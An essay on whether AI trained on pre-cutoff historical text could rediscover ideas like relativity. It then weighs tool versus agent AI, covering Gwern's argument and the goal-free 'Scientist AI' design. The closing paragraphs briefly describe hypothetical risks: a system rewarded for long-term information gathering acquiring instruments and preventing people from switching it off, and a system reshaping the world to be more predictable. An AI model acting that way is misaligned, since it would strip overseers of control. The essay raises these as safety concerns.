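A model trained only on text from before a certain date could show how far prediction alone can go. If it arrived at an idea that people only had later, it couldn't have copied the answer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested giving an AI system all knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) dates the proposal to early 2026. *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a similar test on special relativity, with training data from before 1905. It requires a committee to review the training procedure, so that nobody nudges the AI towards the solution, and warns that the prompt must not contain hints.

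Relativity is a good choice because much of the evidence was already recorded. Einstein could draw on the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the fact that gravity accelerates all objects equally, and a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses how Richard Feynman later reached the same equations, largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. If general relativity can be derived this way, a model might reach it without new observations. However, a model trained only on data up to 1911 couldn't start where Feynman did, because quantum field theory came later. Deriving the theory also wasn't enough to establish it, since astronomers still had to check that the sun bends starlight.

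The same paper uses Max Planck's work to show that a contradiction in existing theory can prompt a new idea. Classical physics implied that the energy a hot object radiates at frequency ν is proportional to ν², which makes the total over all frequencies infinite. A physicist could find this problem by calculation alone, but Planck also had precise new measurements of the radiation to fit, so it is hard to separate the roles of derivation and observation in his discovery.

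To run such a test, researchers have to train a model from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that modern models weren't convincing when prompted to write as people of the past. The paper also reports results for GPT-1914, a small model pretrained on books from 1880 to 1914, which avoided later ideas but wrote less fluently and cogently than people of the time.

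Talkie, the 13-billion-weight model that could solve a few simple Python problems, is still the largest published effort of this kind that *Time Machine Experiments* discusses. Levine and colleagues also measured how well it predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff dates of several historical models, measured on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025.

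These results measure prediction and recall, not discovery, and even the rise in loss is hard to interpret. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, reports that models trained on older text have higher loss on text from later years, whether or not their training data stop in 1840. One of the models that showed this had even been trained on a collection containing one of the test histories. Changes in subject or style may therefore explain some of the rise. Nobody could deduce the result of a future election from old newspapers, so a good test of discovery should cover things that could be worked out from the old record. Levine and colleagues proposed testing inventions such as the helicopter and xerography, and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but had no results when they introduced talkie in April 2026.

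If Talkie failed to invent relativity, that would not yet be much evidence that discovery needs active sampling, because the cause might be its size or its data. Text-recognition software introduces errors when it transcribes old books. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on the raw output was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie also did worse than an identical model trained on the modern web, even on questions that someone in 1930 could have understood.

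A success could also mislead, because later text can get into the corpus through a wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. For example, an earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from that decade.

Invented worlds avoid that problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends hiding simple laws in artificial worlds and testing whether AI systems can find them. If they succeed there but never make comparable advances in real physics, the reason may be that physics has no simple, testable theories left to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has models run their own experiments and requires them to list every experiment that supports a conclusion, include failed operations, and omit any claim not backed by an observation. Researchers could give one model's recorded experiments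 to another model to find out how much choosing them had helped.

### Whether a system without agency would fall behind

If some discoveries require choosing what to observe, safety researchers who want a powerful AI that does not act for itself seem to have a problem. The best-known version of this argument is the writer Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only calculates and answers, like a program that recommends a route, while an agent AI acts on its conclusions.

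Part of the argument is that companies have an economic reason to remove the person who approves each decision. If that person takes up half the total time, even making the AI infinitely fast can only double the overall speed.

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at thinking than tools. A program that learns to choose actions can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem, which experiment to run next and how to design its own successor. If a photo collection contains 99 dogs and one cat, for example, a learner that can ask for more cats will learn to tell cats from dogs much sooner than one that keeps getting dogs. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool, so it can match the best tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does.

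The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile, as Gwern acknowledges. It also compares the agent with a tool working alone. A predictor whose users run experiments and add the results to its data may be slower than an agent, but any limit on what it can eventually find out is much less clear. Many of Gwern's examples involve very little agency. A program that adjusts a network's learning rate or picks the next photo to label makes choices, but these needn't be about influencing the world outside the computer. The argument is strong evidence for choosing data and computations well, but weaker evidence for letting the system that makes those choices also act as it sees fit.

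*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that separates those jobs. The paper divides agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the range of things a system can do). Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals, and its only affordance is giving probabilities. One component generates causal theories that could explain a fixed dataset. Another answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, with more weight on the likelier theories. The system still has to search for good theories, with no guarantee of finding the best, but it does so without gathering new data.

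Passive training alone would not prevent a model from pursuing goals. Dreamer 4 learned to pursue outcomes such as getting a diamond without interacting with the real game during training. A user can also make a plain language model part of an agent by putting a goal in the prompt, carrying out the model's suggestions, adding the results and asking again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that the same method would work on a Scientist AI, and proposes using a second copy of the AI to block dangerous requests. Gwern notes that GPT-3 imitated agents well after learning only to predict text.

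Even answering questions can affect the world. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and make it collapse, but if the system predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank will survive. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives. The proposal tries to avoid this by asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or nobody acted on its answer.

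Nor does choosing informative experiments require goals beyond information. Suppose two theories of how a drug works are equally likely. In one possible experiment, theory A gives a positive result a 90% chance and theory B gives it 10%. In another, the chances are 60% and 50%. The expected information from an experiment is

H(result) − Σ P(theory) × H(result | theory)

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first experiment yields 0.53 bits and the second less than 0.01. A predictor only has to supply the probabilities, and a few lines of separate code can rank the experiments. The ranking would be the same if a positive result meant a cure or a disaster, because nothing in the formula favours either outcome. Unlike expected free energy, it has no term for preferred outcomes.

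This method can still recommend a terrible experiment, such as releasing a virus in a city to learn how it spreads. People or a separate safety check therefore have to veto some of the choices. A system that ranks one experiment at a time is also safer than one rewarded for the total information it gathers over many years, which would have a reason to acquire more instruments and prevent people from switching it off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises a related worry that a system trying to maximise its long-term accuracy could do so by making the world more predictable.
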